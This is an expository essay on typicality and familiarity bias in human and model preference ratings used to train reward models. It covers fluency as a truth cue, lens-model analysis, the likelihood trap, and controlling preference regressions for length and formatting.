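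The usual term for something is more useful than an invented one because other people use it. An explanation that called Rayleigh scattering "fine-particle deflection" could be just as correct, but its reader couldn't look the term up, recognise it in a textbook or use it with a teacher.

The same is true of formats. A recruiter who reads a hundred cover letters expects to find the position near the top and the applicant's experience after it. If an applicant put the same facts into a dialogue between two former colleagues, the recruiter would have to hunt for them. Someone who asks an assistant for a cover letter is therefore usually right to prefer the conventional draft.

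In Zhang and colleagues' regression, a preference for a standard layout that is easier to use would appear as extra credit for typicality. That preference is a bias only if we judge responses by a narrow standard such as factual correctness.

Some evidence suggests that predictable text is easier to read. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) notes that programmers favour idiomatic, repetitive patterns, and cites a finding that people take steadily longer to read a word the less predictable it is. But an average over a whole text may not capture this benefit. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) found that a code snippet's average perplexity did not reliably track how well people understood it. Unusual names, fixed values and quirks in how a model splits text into tokens produced spikes in perplexity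 that had little to do with difficulty. Typicality is also averaged over a whole response, so it may be a poor measure of how much a reader gains from convention, at least in code.

The argument also applies only where people benefit from sharing an expectation. A coffee joke doesn't need to match the jokes other people tell, and a joke is usually worse when the listener sees it coming.

### When ease of reading is a good reason to believe something

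Psychologists often treat the effect of familiarity on belief as an error. In a 1977 experiment, people heard true and false statements and heard some of them again later. They rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people seem to take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that this can be a reasonable thing to do. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields true beliefs more often than chance. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a fluent statement is true:

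P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, then among statements a person has met before, P(fluent | true) = P(fluent), and Bayes' theorem gives P(true | fluent) = P(true). If more than half of those statements are true, a fluent one is more likely true than false.

Suppose that 90% of fluent statements are true. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach cite, people judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If people accept fluent statements at that rate whether or not they are true, they will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Someone who believed every fluent statement would be right 90% of the time.

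The 90% figure is an illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the true proportion directly. They give reasons to think it is high, including that people mostly try to say what they believe and that reference works contain few errors. There are also many ways to get any one fact wrong. The Great Pyramid has one present height, which they give as 138.75 metres, but people could state any number of wrong ones. Unless one wrong height becomes widely repeated, people should hear the true one more often than any other.

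Fluency can help a rater decide which of two responses to trust only if true statements tend to be more fluent than false ones. If both were equally fluent, learning that a statement is fluent wouldn't change its chance of being true. People repeat the pyramid's true height more often than a false one, which is a reason to expect true statements to be more fluent.

Suppose that 60% of true responses and 40% of false ones read easily, and a rater compares one of each. Only the true response reads easily in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of such pairs, and only the false one does in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. When just one of the two reads easily, then, it is the true one 69% of the time. In those cases, a rater who can't check the facts does much better by choosing the response that reads easily than by guessing. How far to trust fluency when other evidence is available is a separate question.

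Language models may weaken the link between fluency and truth. When people write, false claims are sometimes harder to follow because the writer is confused or the claims conflict with other things the reader knows. A model trained to write well can state a false height for a pyramid as smoothly as the true one. Raters whose sense of fluency comes from years of reading human writing may trust that sense too much when they judge a model's responses.

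People can learn to change how they use ease of reading as a cue to truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which easily read statements were false during training and hard ones were true. Afterwards, participants judged hard statements true more often than easy ones. Raters might adjust in the same way if they regularly saw the correct answers after making their choices, but without any such feedback they would have nothing to learn from.

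### When the common answer is wrong

Now suppose the most common answer is a misconception held by 50% of people, while 30% know the truth and the other 20% give various other answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a proof that the correct answer's chance of winning such a vote approaches zero as the number of votes grows. A randomly chosen person is right 30% of the time, but in a vote among 100 people, the correct answer beats the misconception only about 1% of the time.

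The shortcut of always choosing the more expected answer now misleads a rater as well. In 42 of every 100 random pairs, one answer is right and the other is wrong. The wrong answer is the misconception in 30 of those 42 pairs, so a rater who uses the shortcut will choose wrongly in 71% of the 42.

Real tests contain many questions like this. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the 198 hard science problems in GPQA-Diamond for one of two small models, and on 65.7% for the other. Both models were weak for the task, and one was close to guessing even without a vote.

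Models can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most popular answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Shared errors make the expected answer less reliable than the best available source, but it can still be right most of the time.

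TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known collection of common falsehoods. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example from it: "What company makes the objectively best razor a man can get?" Models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training data contains the company's advertising slogan, but no company objectively makes the best razor. *CHORD* (2026) notes that a fluent and common answer to one of these questions may be the false one that the benchmark was built to expose.

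Current models do much better. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, note that they come close to the human baseline on a revised version of the test, in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. That score may overstate how well models resist misconceptions, because the wording alone often reveals which answer is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words, without showing it the questions. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, mainly because true answers contain more denials. This is natural in a test about myths, but it lets a model score well above 50% by favouring denials.

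TruthfulQA shows that expected answers can be systematically wrong. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because its questions were chosen to elicit common misconceptions. People who ask an assistant how to boil an egg or format a date are unlikely to run into a popular myth. The risk is greater for questions about health, history or law, where a mistaken belief can circulate for years.

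### Typical images that don't match the request

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested the automatic metrics that developers use to score how well a generated image fits a request. They compared accurate images with more typical but inaccurate ones. In one example, the request is for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One image fits the request and shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, which most people would consider a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. A metric passes if it scores the cockroach image higher.

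They built thousands of such pairs, covering animals, objects and people. For the pairs about people, "typical" meant matching a social stereotype. Software checked each image against its own description, and the correct and incorrect sets scored almost the same on image quality. Six annotators then judged 900 pairs. The figures below show how often each method chose the correct image.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
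|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and text) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore (trained on human preferences) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Majority of human annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |

A metric that couldn't count branches would be right about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore were right much less often, so they favored the typical image. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it rated each image separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted equal scores as failures. Some of its failures may therefore be ties rather than preferences for the typical image.

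People usually chose the cockroach, which is encouraging. But they were told to judge only whether the image matched the request, and not to prefer an image for being more common, realistic, attractive or prototypical. The study therefore shows that people can set typicality aside when they have been warned about it and the error is visible. Developers often collect preferences by simply asking which of two responses is better, and the study doesn't show what people do in that case.

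PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between images, scored the typical but wrong image higher about two times in three. This is weak evidence that people favour typical images, since PickScore could have learned the tendency from their choices. But the tendency may instead come from CLIP, the family of image-and-text models on which both PickScore and CLIPScore are built, because CLIPScore shows it without any training on preferences.

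### Errors that raters miss

On text tasks, people given more open instructions did worse. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked specific errors in the same responses, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

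Refusing a reasonable request lowered crowdworkers' ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered them much less. One likely reason is that anyone can see a refusal at a glance, whereas finding a factual error may take several minutes of searching. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either confidently or cautiously. They checked a sample of 300 responses themselves for each type of error and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the response was worded confidently. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses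 were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not perfectly neutral, but this alone seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Confidence also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Better responses may simply sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. The missed errors are stronger evidence because in that case the crowdworkers' judgments could be compared with a fact check.

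Hosking and colleagues did not measure typicality, which is different from confidence. A highly unusual response can still sound confident. Even so, their results weaken the argument that familiarity is a reasonable substitute for checking. Crowdworkers who found facts hard to check seem to have relied on how the response sounded, which led them to trust some responses that deserved less trust.

The HelpSteer regression relies on contractors' correctness scores, so it would understate the problem if typical wording led contractors to overlook more mistakes. Of two responses with the same correctness score, the more typical one would then contain more errors on average, and the scores would already include part of the undue credit for typicality. An independent fact-check of a sample of the matched pairs would show whether this happened.

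## The view that familiarity is a valid cue given too much weight

A rater who can't check every claim in two responses has to judge their quality partly from outward signs, such as how typical each response is. On the middle view, relying on typicality is reasonable because typical answers do tend to be more accurate and easier to use. The rater goes wrong only if she gives typicality more or less weight than it deserves.

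### The weight that typicality deserves

Take responses that look the same to the rater in every respect except typicality. Let b be how much better a response really is, on average, for each extra nat per token. Let w be the credit she gives for that nat. Then:

bias = w − b

Suppose that b = 0.3 and w = 0.5, in points on a reward model's scale. Response A is one nat more typical than response B, and the two otherwise look equally good. A is better by 0.3 points on average, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a rater who gave typicality the right weight would pick A about 57% of the time. The rater with w = 0.5 picks it about 62% of the time.

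The extra 0.2 points can make her prefer the wrong response when the less typical one has a visible advantage. Suppose B contains a useful example worth 0.4 points. B is now better by 0.1 on average (0.4 − 0.3), but she judges A better by 0.1 (0.5 − 0.4). She makes this mistake only when the example is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 points, because below 0.3 A is better on average, and above 0.5 she favors B despite the extra weight.

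Ignoring typicality would make her judgments worse. With w = 0, she would undervalue A by 0.3 points instead of overvaluing it by 0.2, and her squared error would rise from 0.04 to 0.09. Telling annotators to disregard familiarity could therefore make their ratings less accurate than leaving the bias uncorrected.

The value of b depends on what the rater already knows. Before she looks up why the sky is blue, the textbook wording of the Rayleigh answer is some evidence that it is right. Once she has confirmed that both explanations are right, the wording is no longer evidence of accuracy, and b falls to whatever typicality still indicates about other hidden qualities. If she keeps w at 0.5 after checking, she counts the same evidence twice. The α of 0.57 that Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer is at best an estimate of w. To find the bias, they would need to subtract b, which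 they did not measure.

b probably differs between tasks as well. Suppose it is 0.7 for factual questions, where the expected answer is usually right, and −0.1 for jokes, which suffer a little from being expected. A rater who applies a w of 0.5 to both gives typicality 0.2 too little on factual questions and 0.6 too much on jokes. In a dataset with three factual questions for every joke, her average bias is (3 × −0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0. A developer who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong, yet the reward model would learn to overrate stale jokes and underrate standard factual answers.

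Real raters may adjust their weights to the task. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with other measured features held constant. This increase was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, while the increase associated with relevance to the prompt was 1.43 points smaller. Chen and colleagues did not measure typicality. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they could not determine whether the shifts were improvements.

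### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists have long compared b with w. Egon Brunswik described judgment as seeing the world through a lens made of imperfect cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. She can't observe the heights directly, but she can count floors and compare a building with its neighbours. A cue's ecological validity is how well it indicates the true height, and its utilization is how much weight she gives it. When a rater judges responses, typicality is the cue, b is its validity and w is its utilization.

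Researchers who use the model fit two regressions to the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the person's judgments. The lens model equation then breaks down achievement, the correlation between judgments and truth:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rᵢ²)]

Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and Rᵢ how well they predict the judgments. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, so it falls when a person weights the cues wrongly. C is the correlation between the parts of truth and judgment that the regressions leave unexplained.

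Suppose a rater has two unrelated cues, clarity and typicality, both measured in standard deviations. Quality depends on them with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and she uses 0.6 and 0.5:

G = (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) / [√(0.6² + 0.3²) × √(0.6² + 0.5²)] ≈ 0.97

The right weights would give a G of 1, and ignoring typicality would give 0.89. Overweighting typicality by two thirds therefore barely reduces how well her ratings track quality. But the error always favours more typical responses, so a model trained on ratings that agree well with an independent measure of quality could still learn to be too typical.

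People can learn good weights if they get feedback. Scholten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which concluded that participants in learning experiments reach high accuracy, although they apply their weights inconsistently. In these experiments, participants find out after each prediction whether they were right. Before they know much about the task, they tend to rely on cues that stand out instead of cues that are valid. A rater who gets no such feedback may keep doing so.

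Measuring validity requires a criterion, which medicine sometimes provides. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The researcher could compare their judgments with how many months each patient lived.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports both how valid each cue is and how much weight language models give it when acting as judges. When post-trained models judged whether reviews were truthful, they rated long, detailed ones as more truthful, although this cue had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They gave no weight to the use of first-person pronouns, the cue most strongly correlated with the truth (−0.33). In a second task, telling AI-written chat messages from human ones, most of the post-trained models weighted the cues in the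 opposite direction to their validity, with values of G from −0.49 to −0.61. Human raters may do better or worse than these models, but the same method would work for them wherever there is a criterion to check their judgments against.

### Judged quality rises with probability and then falls

Ratings of machine-written text suggest that the value of an extra nat of typicality varies, whereas using a single b for each task treats it as constant. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first 20 words of various passages and had it continue each one for 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations covering a wide range of probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

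Ratings rose with log-probability up to a total of about −58 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, that turning point is about −1.9 nats, or a one-in-seven chance, per token. One prompt complained that a company had changed its phone menu to push customers toward email. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of names and stray letters, while one at −86 was a reasonable complaint about the company's excuses. The most probable continuation, at −23, mostly repeated the prompt.

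Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. When GPT-2 sampled at random, fewer than 0.5% of its samples were more probable than the turning point. Over the range that ordinary samples covered, probability was a useful sign of quality, since more probable text generally got better ratings. But when the researchers tried a sampling method that favoured probable text and rejected anything past the turning point, it still performed poorly against standard methods.

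*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation from information theory. A text's information is its negative log-probability, so less probable text carries more information. A source's entropy is the average information in the texts it produces. Meister and colleagues propose that text seems natural when its information is close to the entropy of ordinary human language, dull when it contains much less information, and hard to process when it contains much more.

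They illustrate the idea with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails, so a typical run contains about 60 heads, and 100 heads would look very strange. In the same way, a text made by choosing the most probable option at every step is unlike anything a person would write.

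To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, using several methods to choose each token. Five people rated each of 200 examples per method and task from 0 to 7, scoring stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy. Meister and colleagues estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001).

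This mostly tests text that is too predictable, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side. On that side, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that when a model samples very improbable tokens, its output becomes nonsensical, with grammatical errors and even switches of language.

There is weaker evidence that correctness falls among the most probable answers. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), researchers classified answers to maths and common-sense questions as right if their log-probability passed a threshold and wrong otherwise. Raising the threshold made the classification more accurate up to about −2.5, had little effect between −2.5 and −1.0, and made it less accurate above that. But a stricter threshold also rejects more correct answers, so accuracy would eventually fall even if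 more probable answers were always more likely to be right. The decline therefore doesn't show that the most probable answers were worse.

### Whether the fall belongs to typicality

People rated GPT-2's text, so the curve describes their judgments, and it describes true quality only if those judgments were sound. It is therefore evidence about w. Raters marked down the most predictable text, which counts against the idea that they reward familiarity without limit. They could still give familiarity too much weight at more ordinary levels of typicality, where most preference pairs lie.

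The fall may also come from a few obvious defects. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a terrible most-probable output if its training data is contaminated. Suppose 1% of the translations in a training set are blank by mistake. If each sentence has thousands of good translations, each may have a probability below 1%, which would make the blank the most probable output. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, which excludes the blank, they found more fluent and relevant text. Some kinds of bad output persisted even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

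A rater can easily see that a response is blank or repeats itself. Since b compares responses that otherwise look the same to her, these defects don't necessarily make b negative. Among highly predictable responses with no visible defect, greater typicality could still indicate accuracy. The fall in b would have to come from something less obvious, such as a response that reads smoothly but contains little information.

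The shape also varies between kinds of text. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares quality with improbability across 64 combinations of model and dataset. For human-written text, quality peaked at an intermediate level of improbability in 22 combinations. The curve peaked outside the observed range in six, the relationship was linear in eight, and there was no significant relationship in 28. Overall, the paper interprets its results to mean that coherent writing tends to be better when it is less predictable. If so, b would be negative for much creative work but could still be positive for factual answers.

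### Models already trained on preferences

GPT-2 was a base model, but many preference pairs contain responses from models that have already been through preference training. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, work out what that training does to the relationship. The ideal result gives each response y the probability

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

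where p is the original model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In a large batch of responses from the trained model, the average of log q settles near a fixed value, as the share of heads does over many coin flips. Z is also fixed, so the averages of log p and r/β must add up to about the same total in every large batch. If one batch has an average log p that is 5 nats higher than another's, its average r/β must be about 5 lower.

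Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B preference-trained for helpfulness. They generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 sampling settings. Individual responses that were more probable under the original model tended to get higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But across batches, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures, which make a model choose improbable tokens more often, produced batches with lower average probability and higher average reward. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

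A rater compares individual responses, so the positive correlation is the relevant one for her. The negative correlation matters to a developer choosing a sampling setting. The evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 50,000 data points, because Tan and colleagues made the batches by resampling the same 25 sets of responses.

Neither correlation measures b. The quality score came from the reward model used in training, so any undue credit that raters gave typical responses would probably have passed into the score. That alone could produce a positive correlation across individual responses.

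### Human ratings by decoding method

People have also compared human writing with text from beam search, which is designed to find probable output by keeping several partial versions at each step and extending the most probable ones. Contrastive search picks from the most probable tokens but penalises those that would make the text repetitive. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report average ratings of 2.00 for beam search, 2.30 for contrastive search and 3.26 for human text, on a scale from 1 to 5.

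The ratings come from an earlier experiment in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025), which used six continuations of each of 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews. One continuation was the human original, and Qwen 2.5-7B wrote the other five, each with a different method. Two of the researchers scored all 300 texts on how human-like, fluent and coherent they were, without knowing the source. Their agreement was only fair (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the difference of 0.30 between the two machine methods is weak evidence. The gap of about a point between human and machine text is harder to attribute to noise.

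In one beam search failure from the 2026 paper, Llama 3.1 continued an officer's biography by giving him command of a regiment's 1st battalion, then its 2nd, 3rd and 4th in successive years. After the first two postings, each new one is easy to predict. At one extreme setting, contrastive search instead produced garbled words and stray digits, which are highly atypical. The three scores therefore don't rank texts by typicality alone. The human writers also had the advantage of knowing what happened next.

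Human writing mixes predictable and surprising tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues found that the median token in human text ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but across five models about 18% of tokens fell outside the ten most probable. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, 42% of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, fell outside the top ten, compared with 12% in function words, such as "the" and "of". A text with a few well-chosen surprises can therefore have the same average typicality as one that is slightly odd throughout.

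### What a single weight measures

If quality peaks at some typicality t\*, the weight that typicality deserves depends on which responses a rater is comparing. Suppose that quality falls with the square of the distance from the peak:

quality = constant − c × (t − t\*)²

For two responses with typicalities tA and tB, the difference in quality works out as

quality of A − quality of B = 2c × (t\* − m) × (tA − tB)

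where m is the midpoint between them. The warranted weight b is therefore 2c × (t\* − m). It is positive for pairs below the peak, zero for pairs centred on it and negative for pairs above it. The table uses invented values of t\* = −1.9 and c = 0.25, and in every pair the gap is one nat.

| Typicality of the two responses | Midpoint | Warranted weight b | Bias if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 and −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
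| −1.4 and −2.4 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 and −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

A rater with a fixed weight of 0.5 is mildly biased in the first pair and badly biased in the third. A second rater, whose credit followed the quality curve exactly, would be unbiased in all three. But a researcher who fitted a straight line to the second rater's choices would still report a positive α from pairs like the first, zero from pairs like the second and a negative α from pairs like the third.

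The peak may also differ between kinds of writing. Under the base model that Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues used, human-written news averaged −2.41 nats per token and human-written fiction −2.94. If good text carries about as much information as ordinary human text of its kind, a response at −2.6 is too predictable for fiction and not predictable enough for news. The 0.53-nat difference between the genres is nearly as large as the typical gap of 0.62 between equally correct HelpSteer responses, though the two figures come from different base models.

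The positive α from HelpSteer is therefore an average over the range of responses that one Nvidia model produced, mostly for document tasks and questions. It could come from raters who correctly prefer the more typical of two responses below the peak, or from raters who still reward typicality above it. Adding the square of typicality to the regression, separately for each task, would show whether ratings level off as typicality increases. A researcher would then need an independent measure of quality over the same range, such as a fact-check, to see whether ratings level off where quality peaks.

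## Separating familiarity from length, formatting and fluency

The more predictable of two responses may also be longer, better formatted or easier to read, and a rater may have chosen it for any of these reasons. The HelpSteer test matched responses on correctness but on none of these properties.

Longer responses tend to be more typical, and people tend to prefer them. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people put questions to pairs of anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

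Formatting probably works similarly. Once a response starts a numbered list, a base model can predict the next number almost perfectly, and a reader in a hurry may prefer the list because it is easy to scan.

Fluency, or ease of reading, is harder to control for than length or formatting. It may be a confound, since clean prose is both easier to predict and easier to read than clumsy prose. But it may also be how familiarity influences raters. The psychological argument for typicality bias is that familiar text seems better because it is easy to process. If that is right, a researcher who compared only equally readable responses would remove the effect they were trying to measure, and might report no bias even if there was a lot.

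Controlling for a property can therefore mislead as badly as ignoring it. Leaving length or coherence out of the regression can inflate α. But if a developer corrects for length by subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every 50 extra words, the rewards improve only when those words are padding. When the extra words explain why sunsets are red in an answer about the blue sky, the penalty trains the model to leave out something useful.

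Annotators' preference for longer responses could be a bias or a sign of quality, and there is evidence for both. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of medical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer but no better on the measures most important for safety. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length, and both lowered the models' accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. This shows lost quality only if annotators are right to favour length, because "accuracy" here means agreement with them. If they give length too much credit, a reward model that stopped doing so would agree with them less often and still be an improvement.

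### Regression controls

The cheapest remedy is to measure the suspect properties and add them to the regression. Arena.ai, which ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers, does this under the name "style control", and has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. Huang and colleagues used the same formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = ln 10 × (rA − rB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

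Here rA and rB are the ratings of the two chatbots. Each z compares the answers on one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. The comparison is (fA − fB) / (fA + fB), so a 300-token answer compared with a 100-token answer gets 200/400, or 0.5. The researcher then divides this value by its standard deviation, so γ is the change in log-odds when the value rises by one standard deviation.

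| Feature | Arena.ai, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In Arena.ai's data, an advantage of one standard deviation in length multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.28 (exp(0.249)), while formatting had little effect. In the first round of RSI Arena, lists and bold text seemed to matter more than length, but in the second round, held within weeks of the first, the weight on bold text disappeared. Some of this variation is noise, because the ratings used only 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. But long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, and when features are correlated, a regression can divide their joint effect in several ways that fit almost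 equally well.

In the first round of RSI Arena, one chatbot's median answer was 61 tokens, and it came last even after style control. Its developer, an AI agent, received the votes and trained it further. Its median answer grew to 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. If style control had removed the full effect of longer answers, the extra length alone could not explain this gain. The training may have improved the answers in other ways, or the fuller answers may have been better by more than the formula allowed for.

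In a much larger study, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, covering 116 models. They reconstructed the text visible when each person voted, then estimated how the odds of winning changed with each feature, controlling for which model wrote the answer. The table gives the change in odds for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

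| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses about 127,000 votes because some answers lacked a language measurement. A researcher who had measured only lists would have reported an effect of 16.8%, but almost all of that comes from other features that accompany lists. The estimate of α has the same limitation as the first column, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues controlled for correctness at most.

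The result for vocabulary variety does not fit well with the view that raters simply like predictable text. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to an answer's total length. Repeated words are easy to predict, so varied vocabulary should usually lower typicality, yet it was more strongly associated with winning than any other feature in the full model. But the measure also rises when an answer uses more technical or topic-specific terms, so voters may have been rewarding specific answers.

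The researchers did not include a direct measure of predictability. In an earlier release of the data, they scored answers with CamemBERT, a French language model, and the score added nothing once they controlled for length and readability. They warn that this may not hold for the current release. The earlier result is still the nearest thing to a test of typicality with length controlled, and it does not support a separate preference for predictable text.

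The effect of formatting seems to have depended on the task, which suggests that voters weren't rewarding it indiscriminately. Code blocks raised a response's odds of winning by 13.1% when the prompt asked for code and lowered them by 6.1% when it asked for a piece of writing. Bold text helped with explanations and summaries but apparently not with translations, where emphasis is of little use. These differences are only tentative because the prompts were sorted into tasks by a rough keyword rule.

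Adjusted rankings can also be checked against tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70, and the fully adjusted one at 0.64. Full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 ranked models by at least ten places without bringing the ranking closer to measured ability. The differences are within the margin of error, and benchmarks with right and wrong answers don't measure how clearly a response is laid out, so these results can't show that formatting is a sign of quality. They do weaken the assumption that an adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues leave the question open and call for an experiment that varies presentation at random while keeping the content the same.

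### Matching

A researcher can compare only responses of about the same length instead of adjusting for length afterwards. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) discards pairs of responses that differ too much in length when testing AI judges for other biases. Matching has an advantage over regression because the researcher needn't guess whether length's effect is a straight line, a curve or a threshold. Whatever the shape, length cannot explain a choice between two 200-word responses.

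Two answers of equal length can still differ in every other way. One 200-word answer may address the question throughout, while half of another is introduction. The more typical answer may also have clearer headings or fewer mistakes, and α would then include the effect of those differences on annotators' preferences.

Matching also changes which comparisons remain. When a good answer needs to be longer than a poor one, most pairs of equal length are unusual, such as a very terse good answer against a heavily padded poor one. Raters' preferences in those pairs may be a poor guide to their preferences in the rest. If better responses are nearly always longer, almost no pairs can be matched, as happened with a set of legal documents described below.

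Choosing pairs of texts for their wide gaps in predictability overstates those gaps, because each is partly due to chance. Nik Khah and Bahreini allowed for this when they looked among one model's stories for pairs that were similar in length but differed in predictability. They chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half. The gap was 0.18 nats per token on those tokens, compared with 0.26 on the tokens used for choosing.

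### Changing one property by rewriting

A stronger method than comparing existing responses is to change a single property of one response and ask which version people prefer. This is easy for some formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed features such as bold text from responses that contained them, making 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, although the two versions were otherwise identical.

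Length is harder to isolate because making a text longer always changes something else about it. Researchers usually ask a language model to change only one property, but the model also corrects spelling, smooths grammar and tidies the layout.

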